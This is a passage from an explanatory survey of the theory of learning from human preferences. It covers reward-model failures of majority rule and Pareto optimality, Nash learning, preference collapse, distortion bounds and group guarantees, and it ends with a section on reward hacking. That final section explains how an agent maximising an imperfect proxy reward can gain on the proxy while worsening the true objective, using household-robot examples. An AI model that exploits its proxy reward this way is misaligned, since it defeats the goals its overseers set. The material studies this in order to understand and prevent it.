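In their counterexample, each response has a score for detail and a score for friendliness. Sixty percent of raters value both equally, while the other 40% only want less detail. The three responses are a = (2,1), b = (1,1) and c = (0,0). From best to worst, the larger group ranks them a-b-c and the smaller group ranks them c-b-a. The votes are 60 to 40 in every comparison, so the best fit puts the reward of b exactly halfway between those of a and c. With these features, that requires a weight of zero on friendliness, and the weight on detail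 is about 0.27.

Adding a near-copy of each response hardly changes the fit. Suppose the copy of c has 0.001 less detail and 0.002 more friendliness. Both groups prefer it to c, the larger because the gain in friendliness outweighs the loss of detail and the smaller because it has less detail. But the fitted reward depends almost entirely on detail, so it ranks the copy below c. The reward can contradict this unanimous preference because the two responses are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order barely worsens the fit.

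The example matters more when the "voters" are principles. Some companies train models on judgements of which response better follows written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a response could then get a higher reward than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic. Unanimity is also much more likely among three principles than among hundreds of raters.

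Pareto optimality can still fail with a more flexible reward model, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. The proof for polynomials uses more responses as the degree goes up, so the reward function is never flexible enough to fit them all. A larger model can therefore fix any given example, but Pareto optimality will still fail on another.

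The failure of Pareto optimality is an approximation error, because it disappears under the test for objective-level failures, which allows unlimited capacity. A reward model that can score each response separately ranks by Borda count, and a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda count. The conflict with the majority remains even with unlimited capacity, so it is an objective-level failure if the people concerned want majority rule.

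### Repairing the reward model

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it breaks so many axioms. Their answer assumes that at most one rater labels each comparison, so the recorded share of people who prefer y to z is always 0 or 1. They show that if some response wins all its comparisons in such data, the reward model gives it the highest reward, even if there are cycles among the other responses.

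The assumption is realistic, since engineers often collect only one label per pair. But the Condorcet winner in this result is the winner according to the recorded labels, which may not agree with the population, so a reward model can fit the labels and still misrepresent the majority. If one of the five voters, drawn independently at random for each pair, provides its label, then R always beats G, and B beats each of the others with probability 0.6. B, the majority's choice, therefore wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time, while R wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, B beats R, R beats G and G beats B, so the labels form a cycle although the population's majority preferences do not.

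When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their labels with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. The fitted reward then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, a method known as the *Copeland rule*. In the five-voter example, B wins two contests, R wins one and G wins none, so B comes first. However, a 51% majority then counts as much as a unanimous vote. If the majority labels contain no cycle, widening the gaps between rewards always improves the fit, so engineers need some other way to limit the gaps.

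Majority labels are not enough when rewards must be a weighted sum of features. Ge and colleagues prove that, under this constraint, every rule based only on which response the majority prefers in each pair violates Pareto optimality in some case. Their own method builds the ranking from the top down. At each step, it picks the response with the most majority wins among those that can come next without contradicting a unanimous preference or producing a ranking that no weighted sum of the features could give. The method satisfies both axioms, provided that each rater's preferences follow a weighted sum of the same features.

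Hollender and Kraiczy change the data instead. For rewards that are weighted sums, they recover Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions when the differences between compared responses are all equally large and point in every direction equally often, because no unanimous comparison is then too small or too rare to matter. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Real comparisons are much less uniform, so Hollender and Kraiczy suggest choosing or reweighting them to make them more uniform, but leave the effect of this to future work.

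Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, build the axioms into the fitting problem. Each response's reward is a weighted sum of its features plus a correction specific to that response. A linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, finds the smallest corrections that make the rewards agree with every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. If the preferences form a cycle, the method first drops some majority preferences to break it, but never a unanimous one.

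The corrections guarantee that the axioms hold for the responses in the data, but a new response has no correction. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also fit a version that makes the weighted sum as accurate as possible on its own. They tested it on data in which groups of five people each ranked four statements on a political or social question. Without corrections, the weighted sum contradicted 1.39% of the unanimous and majority preferences, compared with 17.51% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 0.44% and 2.24%. The method was fitted to these same preferences, so the percentages don't show how well it would rank new statements.

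### Nash learning from human feedback

If majority preferences form a cycle, every ranking of the options contradicts at least one of them. A policy doesn't need a ranking, though, because it can choose at random. A lottery assigns a probability to each option, and its score against another lottery is the average share of people who prefer an option drawn from the first to one drawn from the second. A *maximal lottery* scores at least 50% against every other lottery.

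When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, it gives each colour a probability of one third, just as the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move equally often.

Suppose the cycle is uneven, with R beating B by 55% to 45%, B beating G by 60% to 40%, and G beating R by 65% to 35%. The margins are 10, 20 and 30 points. Each colour's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so R gets one third, B one half and G one sixth. Against this lottery, someone who always plays R gains 10 points half the time and loses 30 points one sixth of the time, so the gains and losses cancel. The same is true of B and G.

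Nash learning from human feedback uses this idea to train language models. Engineers first train a *preference model*, which takes two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer one of them. The policy then plays a game against a second policy. Each produces a response, and each tries to make the response that people prefer. Training looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent:

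max over π, min over π′, of P(π preferred to π′).

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random. In their experiments with Gemma 2, a method of this type produced "blue" in the five-voter example, whether or not green was an option. With the cyclic preferences, it produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green, apparently by chance.

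Maximal lotteries get round Arrow's theorem by allowing the result to be random and by restricting the preferences people can have over lotteries. Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved that if these preferences meet certain technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only way to satisfy versions of Pareto and independence while treating everyone alike.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method still finds the Condorcet winner when the preference model gets the percentages wrong, as long as it gets the direction of every majority right. The KL penalty also seems to do no harm. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* finds that such penalties improve the axiomatic properties of the game's solution, while Borda fails important axioms with or without them.

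Halpern and colleagues note that an exact copy of a response has no effect on a maximal lottery, but a paraphrase can affect it, however close it is to the original. With so many possible texts, there may also be no single response that beats all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that there is still always a smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside the group. For a summary of the French Revolution, this might be a set of good summaries, any of which would be acceptable.

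### Preference collapse

A policy might vary its answers because majority preferences form a cycle, or because people disagree and each view deserves a share of the answers. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a policy that reflects this split would give A 60% of the time. The maximal lottery instead follows majority rule and gives A every time, because A is the Condorcet winner.

RLHF doesn't preserve the proportions either, even if its reward model is perfect. The Bradley-Terry rewards for this example differ by log 1.5, or about 0.41. The exact optimum multiplies the starting odds of A by 1.5^(1/β), so the probability of A depends on both β and the starting model:

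| KL weight β | Starting model gives A 50% | Starting model gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Researchers call this *preference collapse*, where the policy gives the most popular answer far more often than its popularity justifies. A larger penalty slows the collapse, but it pulls the policy towards the starting model, which need not match people's preferences. The policy gets the proportions right only in the top left cell, which also shows the remedy. If engineers replace the KL penalty with a bonus of weight 1 for the policy's randomness (entropy), the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), which matches the Bradley-Terry proportions exactly.

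Shi and colleagues studied whether a game could do the same without a reward model. They considered games in which the payoff depends only on the share of people who prefer one response to the other. They proved that no smooth payoff function that engineers could learn from data guarantees a single solution with the right proportions, even when people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. The theorem covers only exact proportions and payoffs of this kind, so the entropy bonus doesn't contradict it.

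Liu, Long and colleagues are more optimistic about a weaker kind of variety, where Nash learning mixes several responses. They prove that, without ties, this happens exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Under the Luce model, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows. With three raters, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. But this again depends on having few raters. In the population behind the Luce model, the response with the largest weight beats every other, so with enough raters Nash learning would collapse to a single response too.

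Collapse is harmless, and even desirable, when a question has a correct answer, but it matters when people ask for opinions or advice. Proportional answers don't satisfy everyone either, since a person who finds A morally wrong will object to getting it 60% of the time. *Mission Impossible* argues that when groups make conflicting moral judgements about the same action in the same situation, no single policy can satisfy them all, except in degenerate cases. Engineers could let the response depend on who is asking, so that the same question from different people is treated as separate prompts. That works for tone or religious advice, but not for decisions that affect other people, such as whether a chatbot should help with dangerous research.

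### Strategic labelling

All of this assumes that raters label honestly, but they may have a reason not to. In the five-voter example, Borda chooses R, although three people would rather have B. If two of those three pretend to prefer G to R, R's total falls from 7 to 5 and B wins with 6. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem generalises this. If a rule always picks a single winner, each of at least three options can win, and people may have any ranking, then either one person dictates the result or someone can sometimes get a better outcome by lying. The theorem doesn't show that raters will lie. In RLHF, they usually see only a few pairs and have little idea how their labels will affect the model, but an organised group with a political or commercial interest could learn enough to try. Choosing at random is one way to avoid this problem too. If the rule picks a random person and follows that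 person's first choice, nobody gains by lying, and each answer appears in proportion to the number of people who like it best. However, an answer that 1% of people love and everyone else finds appalling will appear 1% of the time.

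## How far can training on pooled comparisons fall short of the best average outcome?

If the true objective is the highest average utility across users, the strength of people's preferences matters as well as how many people prefer each response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the more consistently a person chooses one response over another, the stronger that person's preference is, but pooling comparisons from different people loses much of this information.

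### Why average choices don't reveal average rewards

Suppose one third of raters choose answer A over answer B 90% of the time, while the other two thirds choose B 70% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, if someone chooses A with probability p, their reward for A exceeds their reward for B by log(p/(1 − p)). The first group therefore puts A ahead by 2.20, and the second puts B ahead by 0.85. On average, A is ahead by (2.20 − 2 × 0.85)/3 = 0.17, but it wins only (90 + 30 + 30)/3 = 50% of the comparisons.

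Swapping the names of the two answers gives a second population, in which B is better on average and the comparisons still split evenly. If every comparison comes from a new, anonymous rater, no amount of data is enough to distinguish the two populations.

The shortfall comes from the shape of the logistic function. A reward gap of 1 raises the chance of being chosen from 50% to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%, so a preference that is three times as strong has less than twice the effect. If the function were a straight line, we could calculate the average gap exactly from the share of wins.

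Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove a general version. With at least two responses and two types of user, no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, whatever continuous function links rewards to choices. One of their proofs scales up everyone's rewards and adds indifferent people to keep the averages the same. For example, if rewards are multiplied by 100 and the original raters become 1% of the population, the average rewards don't change, but 99% of the comparisons are now coin tosses. Larger factors bring the data as close to pure coin tosses as you like, so no number of comparisons fixed in advance is enough to learn the ranking.

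The dilution proof requires enormous rewards and concerns finite data. The failure in the example of A and B comes from the objective itself, since it occurs without enormous rewards and doesn't depend on the data being finite.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the damage with summaries of different lengths. Three equally common types of user have these rewards:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
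| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average. Against long ones, they win with probability σ(−3) for the first type and σ(1) for the other two, an average of (4.7% + 73.1% + 73.1%)/3 = 50.3%. The same holds against short ones. The reward model ranks responses by how often they win, so it puts medium first, and DPO does the same.

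The fitted advantage of medium summaries is only about 0.013, so how much harm it does depends on the weight of the KL penalty. If the starting model produces all three lengths equally often, the trained model produces medium summaries 64% of the time with a weight of 0.01 and almost always with a weight of 0.001.

A user who likes compromise may not mind this result, but the same effect can hide serious harm to a minority. In another example from the paper, 90% of users slightly prefer one response, giving it a reward of 1 and the alternative 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and give it −10. It wins 56% of comparisons, although its average reward is −0.1 and the alternative's is 0.5.

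Shirali and colleagues also explain why they take the average as the goal. Comparisons leave an unknown constant in each person's rewards. They prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine people's rewards that ranks responses the same way whatever these constants are. Maximising the reward of the worst-off person doesn't meet this requirement, because the comparisons don't show who is worst off.

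Equal weights still assume that everyone's rewards are on the same scale. The Bradley-Terry model infers how strong a rater's preferences are from how consistently they choose, so a careless rater appears to have weak preferences, and the comparisons alone can't correct this.

### The ranking depends on which pairs people compare

As the five-voter example showed, the reward model's ranking depends on how often engineers sample each response for comparison, so the sampling can determine whether the response with the best average ranks first. Suppose half the users give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best.

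If the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two share the rest equally, the reward model correctly ranks the second answer highest. If the third answer makes up 4%, the model wrongly ranks the first answer highest. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions doesn't correct this error.

The result also depends on how noisy people's choices are. When engineers sample all three answers equally often, the reward model wrongly scores the first highest. If raters were twice as noisy, it would score the second highest. More noise moves the reward gaps onto a straighter part of the logistic curve, where averaging choices is closer to averaging rewards.

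To see how often sampling matters, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated different groups' rewards for the possible answers by fitting a choice model to the survey responses. For 306 questions, or 20%, some change in the sampling altered the Borda ranking, and for 136 of them it altered the top answer. In half of the cases, moving 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough. The Borda ranking can therefore be fragile for realistic patterns of opinion, but these figures don't measure how often it goes wrong for chatbots.

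### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. They give every user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. A user chooses x over y with probability

σ(k · (u(x) − u(y))),

where k measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, the letter used above for the weight of the KL penalty.) With k = 5, people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of cases.

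The *distortion* of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves with unlimited comparisons, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average, while one with a distortion of 2.5 guarantees only 40% of it.

If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

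(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)).

This is about 1.1 for k = 1, 2.5 for k = 5 and 5 for k = 10. It grows without limit as k increases, because people who never make mistakes reveal nothing about how strong their preferences are.

The proof uses populations like this one, with k = 5. About 32% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 68% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.2. The first group chooses the special answer over any other 99.3% of the time, and the second group does so 26.9% of the time, which makes 50% overall. Comparisons between two of the other answers also split 50/50. The data therefore don't show which answer is special, and if there are many answers, any method will usually miss it. The special answer has an average utility of 0.32, and the others have 0.14, a ratio of 2.3.

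Replacing 0.2 with smaller values, and adjusting the group sizes to keep every comparison even, brings the ratio up to 2.5. The average utilities then all shrink towards zero, so the worst ratios occur when the outcomes differ little in average utility. But at 0.2, the loss is already 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If each user makes two or more comparisons, the bound still holds for any method that gives an answer no more than an equal share of the probability when that answer loses to every other answer by majority vote. These methods include RLHF without a KL constraint and Nash learning. A method that breaks this rule might use the pattern of each user's choices to find the special answer.

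### How Nash learning and RLHF compare

Nash learning achieves the lower bound exactly. The proof is short. Let s = σ(k) − 1/2. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is k/4, and it rises by s as the difference in utility goes from 0 to 1. It follows that, for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(k(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (k/4)·u − s·v.

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy that stays equally close to the starting model, including the one with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over users and responses therefore gives

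0 ≤ (k/4)·U(Nash) − s·U(best).

So U(best)/U(Nash) is at most (k/4)/s for every population, every way of sampling pairs and every starting model. This upper bound equals the lower bound.

RLHF has weaker guarantees. With no limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the lower bound (6.4 for k = 5), and for large k it is at least about k. When the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially with k.

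A version of Gölz and colleagues' construction shows how. Let k = 5, and suppose users value three answers as follows:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

Suppose also that c makes up 99.8% of the sampled responses, so nearly every comparison is against c. Answer b wins 3.1% of its comparisons with c, because a few users like it very much, and a wins 3.0%. The reward model therefore ranks b above a, although users choose a over b 71% of the time when shown both. If the starting model almost never produces c, and the KL limit prevents the policy from changing that, the policy can only shift between a and b. RLHF shifts it towards b, which has about an eighth of a's average utility. With k = 10, the same construction makes the two differ by a factor of more than 600.

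Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if engineers choose which responses to pair with each other, instead of drawing both independently from one distribution. They worry about public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### When comparisons come from the starting model

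The exponential example depends on a difference between the responses people compare and those the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without this difference. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the original paper, shows that when both responses in each pair come from the starting model, the distortion of RLHF is at most a constant times k. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

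If the comparisons and the starting model have different distributions over responses, the distortion in a typical regime is roughly proportional to k·B, where B is an upper bound on the natural logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability in the comparisons to its probability in the starting model. If no response is more than 1,000 times as likely in one as in the other, B is about 6.9.

Oko and colleagues' positive result changes both the sampling assumption and the algorithm. They analyse RLHF with *reward clipping*, which cuts off extreme rewards before the policy is trained on them. They attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch in sampling, but their guarantee is for the clipped version.

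The example with a, b and c supports their diagnosis. Answer c has by far the highest fitted reward, so RLHF shifts probability to c whenever the KL limit allows it. The policy can give b more than 90% of the time only if the starting model produces c with probability below 10^(−100). This calculation fits the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

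For long responses, though, an extreme mismatch may not be so rare, because the log ratio adds up over tokens. If engineers reuse comparisons of another model's responses, and each token in a 500-token response is 10% more likely under that model than under the starting model, the log ratio for the response is about 48. The guarantee is then very weak, although the actual loss may be much smaller than it allows. Collecting new comparisons of the starting model's own responses avoids the problem.

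Matched sampling doesn't avoid the lower bound. In the example with the special answer, either answer is equally likely to win each comparison, however engineers sample the pairs. So for k = 5, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average utility from one comparison per user. The same summary describes the model that RLHF produces under matched sampling as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. That is too generous if "best possible" means the best policy that someone who knew everyone's utilities could choose.

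### What more information about raters buys

The lower bound for all methods assumes that each rater makes one comparison. Suppose instead that each rater compares A and B several times, and that the answers are independent. In the earlier example, one third of raters choose A 90% of the time and two thirds choose it 30% of the time. With two comparisons each, a rater picks A both times with probability

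(0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 33%.

If everyone were indifferent, this would be 25%, so the engineers learn that raters disagree. But swapping the names of A and B also gives 33%, so they still can't tell which answer is better on average. With three comparisons they can, because raters pick A all three times in 26.1% of cases and B all three times in 22.9%, and swapping the names reverses these figures.

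Two comparisons per person still help with an approximation. Shirali and colleagues expand the average choice probability around the average reward gap, Δ̄:

average of σ(Δ) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½σ″(Δ̄) · Var(Δ).

Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term. The second term requires the variance of the gap across people, which engineers can estimate when they know that two labels came from the same rater. In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user, ordinary DPO preferred compromise responses that were not the best on average, and the corrected version moved towards the best ones. But the correction is only approximate, and it does not break the tie in the example of A and B.

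Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of comparisons per rater must grow in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the smallest difference in average utility that the engineers want to detect. No fixed number works for every population. If a rater chooses A with probability p, the chance of any particular sequence of d choices is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so the comparisons determine only the averages of p, p², …, p^d across raters. The correct ranking depends on the average of the utility gap, log(p/(1 − p)), which isn't a polynomial in p. Two populations can therefore share all d averages but have opposite rankings.

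The obvious method estimates each rater's reward gap separately and averages the estimates. It can need about 1/ε² comparisons per rater, because forcing each estimate into the permitted range biases it. Aiyer and Shao reduce the number to about log(1/ε) by scoring the results differently. If A wins W times out of d, one of their methods gives it a score of

H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0.

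With three comparisons, the possible scores are 1.83, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.83. The average score in the example is about 0.01, which has the right sign but is much smaller than the true gap of 0.17. The error shrinks exponentially as the number of comparisons grows. Another version randomly chooses how many comparisons to use from each rater. It sometimes needs many, but in simulations it averaged between 1 and 2.24.

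These results rely on independent answers. A person who remembers their first choice will probably repeat it, in which case the second answer adds no information. Gölz and colleagues don't assume independence, which is one reason their bound for many methods still holds with extra comparisons. Data from each person are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao point out that a Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

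An assumption about people can replace extra comparisons. If their reward gaps are spread symmetrically around the average, the answer that wins more than half the time is also better on average. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, assumes this symmetry. The example of A and B violates it, because a small group has strong preferences and a large group has mild, opposing ones.

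Engineers can also find out what type of user each rater is, train a separate reward model for each type, and average the results. For the summaries, this would recover the averages of 1.33, 1 and 1.33. Shirali and colleagues suggest using the averaged reward to relabel the comparisons and then running ordinary DPO on them. The drawback is having to train and store one reward model per type.

Another drawback of avoiding the separate reward models is that engineers have to discard many labelled pairs. Suppose all types of rater are equally common and one rater of every type labels each pair. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can then find the best policy for the average reward, with a suitable change of scale, if engineers keep only the pairs on which everyone agrees. For example, suppose three types of rater compare A and B, and one type chooses A 90% of the time while the other two choose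 it 30% of the time. All three raters choose A with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081, and all three choose B with probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 0.50, exactly three times the average reward gap (0.17 after rounding).

Only 13% of the pairs in this example are unanimous, so the method discards the other 87%. With ten types, all close to indifferent, only about one pair in 500 would remain. Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods can't avoid discarding this data. With more than three types, a loss function that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the starting model can't reliably find the best policy, even with unlimited data, unless it ignores every disagreement.

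The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning the language model Llama-3-8B on comparisons from three simulated types who cared only about length. The policy's agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4% with ordinary DPO to 71.7%. A separate reward model's agreement rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the researchers drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, and these gains don't account for the labels they discarded.

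### Guarantees for groups

Some groups can be badly off even when average utility is high, and using the same policy for everyone limits how high that average can be. Suppose half of users value only the first of two answers and the other half value only the second. Any single policy gives an average utility of 0.5, but if the chatbot's answer can depend on which half a user belongs to, everyone can get the answer they value.

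Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use this idea to extend the guarantee of Nash learning to many groups at once, still with only one comparison per user. Engineers specify the groups in advance, and the system has to know which groups each user belongs to. The groups may overlap, so a user could count as a parent, a coffee expert and someone who works from home. Training keeps a separate distribution over responses for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' distributions. Each comparison updates the distributions for all of the user's groups.

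With enough data, each group's distortion, measured against the best single policy for that group, is at most Gölz and colleagues' lower bound. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group shrinks. In the worst case, people's preferences can't be predicted from their group, and the bound can't improve. If all members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

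Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person for training. They looked at six overlapping groups, one of which was everyone together. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning served its worst-served group less well than no training, even though it raised average utility for the whole population. They chose the groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, and other groups might benefit less.

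*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decisions affecting everybody, such as how to allocate donated kidneys, should maximise average utility subject to limits on the harm to any person or group. It assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features. The system's *impact* is then a list of numbers showing how much its decisions change each feature on average, compared with choosing at random. Multiplying the impact by a person's weights gives that person's gain or loss. Average utility is therefore a linear function of the impact, and the possible impacts form a convex set, which makes the optimisation tractable.

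Measuring gains from a common starting point also removes the unknown constant in each person's rewards. If everyone's utilities share a scale, protecting the worst-off person then becomes a meaningful goal, which it could not be with comparisons alone. But the method requires each person's weights, so engineers still have to collect enough comparisons from each person or group to estimate those weights.

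## Is every imperfect reward unsafe to maximise?

A reward function will probably differ a little from what people want, however engineers obtain it. How much the difference matters depends on what happens when a policy maximises that reward function. Some theorems imply that almost every difference is dangerous, but they rely on a very strict definition of danger or assume an extremely capable agent.

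### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If J is a policy's expected total reward, this means that some policies π and π′ satisfy

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Switching from π to π′ then looks like progress on the proxy but makes things worse. A tie on either reward doesn't count.

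Their main example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1, so the true reward is [1,1,1], but the engineers forgot the kitchen and the proxy is [1,1,0]. If the robot can pick any set of rooms, the pair is unhackable. When one set scores higher than another on the proxy, it leads by at least 1, and the other set can gain at most 1 from the kitchen, so the other set's true reward can't be higher. If the engineers also forget the bedroom, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but has a lower true reward.

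Ignoring differences between rooms can also be harmless. If the true values are [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy that values every room at 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, but the proxy assigns a higher value to the two rooms.

Now suppose the robot can choose at random, and the proxy is [1,1,0] again. Cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise doing nothing has an expected proxy reward of 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen has 0. Their expected true rewards are 0.5 and 1, so the pair is hackable after all.

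Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including random ones, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. Rescaling a reward or adding potential shaping is safe because neither changes the ranking.

The theorem holds because a policy's value is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, its *visit counts*. For the robot, these are the probabilities of cleaning each room. If a policy cleans each room with probability 0.5, raising the attic's probability by 0.1 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.2 raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.1. In general, each reward function rises fastest in a particular direction as the visit counts change. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. The proof only requires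 that the set of policies include one from which a small step in any direction stays within the set.

A shorter proof works for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. If a pair is unhackable, some policy is best on both rewards and some policy is worst on both. We can rescale each reward so that the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Following the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise then scores λ on both scales. If another policy scored 0.7 on the proxy but 0.4 on the true reward, the mixture with λ = 0.55 would be worse on the proxy and better on the true reward, so the pair would be hackable. The same argument applies whenever a policy's two scores differ, so an unhackable pair must give every policy the same score on both scales.

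Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose proxy reward is within any fixed distance of the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. For example, a policy that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen scores 2 on both rewards. Always cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, and cleaning the attic 99% of the time, lowers the proxy reward to 1.99 but raises the true reward to 2.99.

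### Finite sets of policies

If the agent can only choose from a finite set of policies, there is usually an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. We can find one by gradually turning the true reward into its opposite. Every preference between two policies passes through a tie before it reverses. At the first tie, the new reward differs from the true one but has not yet reversed any preference.

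*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. Suppose the robot's only options are to clean the attic never, half the time or always. A positive reward for the attic ranks these policies in one order, a negative reward ranks them in the opposite order, and a reward of zero ties all three, so no reward ties just two of them. The corrected theorem excludes such cases, which are rare in practice.

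Even the corrected theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, which may not be the engineers' proxy. For example, if the robot's probabilities have to be whole percentages, it has finitely many policies, but [1,1,0] is still hackable.

The same paper extends the idea to *world models*, which predict what each action will lead to, so an agent can plan without trying things out in reality. A world model is *exploitable* if it reverses the true order of some pair of policies, even with the correct reward function. Value is not linear in the transition probabilities, so the proof compares the directions in which predicted value and true value rise fastest at each policy. Where the directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. If the directions always match, the world model ranks all policies correctly. Otherwise it is exploitable, unless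 one of the two values is the same for every policy.

For finite sets of policies, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no guarantee like the one for rewards. Its counterexample isn't alarming, though, because it consists of three policies that every world model ranks in the same order. There is no harmless disagreement between world models here only because they can't disagree about these policies at all.

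### What the strict definition leaves out

A single reversal makes a pair hackable, however small it is and however unlikely training is to find it. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. For example, it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident. They also state that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

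Even so, they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and therefore unsafe to optimise. But a hackable reward isn't necessarily unsafe to optimise. A proxy of [1,1,5] is hackable because it prefers the kitchen alone to the other two rooms, but a robot that maximises it exactly will clean the whole house, so the objective gap is zero. A proxy of [1,1,0] is unhackable when the robot picks a fixed set of rooms, but the robot may leave the kitchen dirty because the proxy is indifferent to it. An unhackable proxy does guarantee that the true reward never falls as the proxy rises, wherever training stops.

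One way to relax the definition is to ignore small reversals, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does for world models. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any event after an action is off by at most one percentage point. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total reward is at most 10, and a policy that is better than another by more than 0.83 in reality can't be worse by more than 0.83 under the model. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is at most 100 and the limit rises to 49.7. A model that is good enough for short plans may therefore be useless for long ones.

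### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

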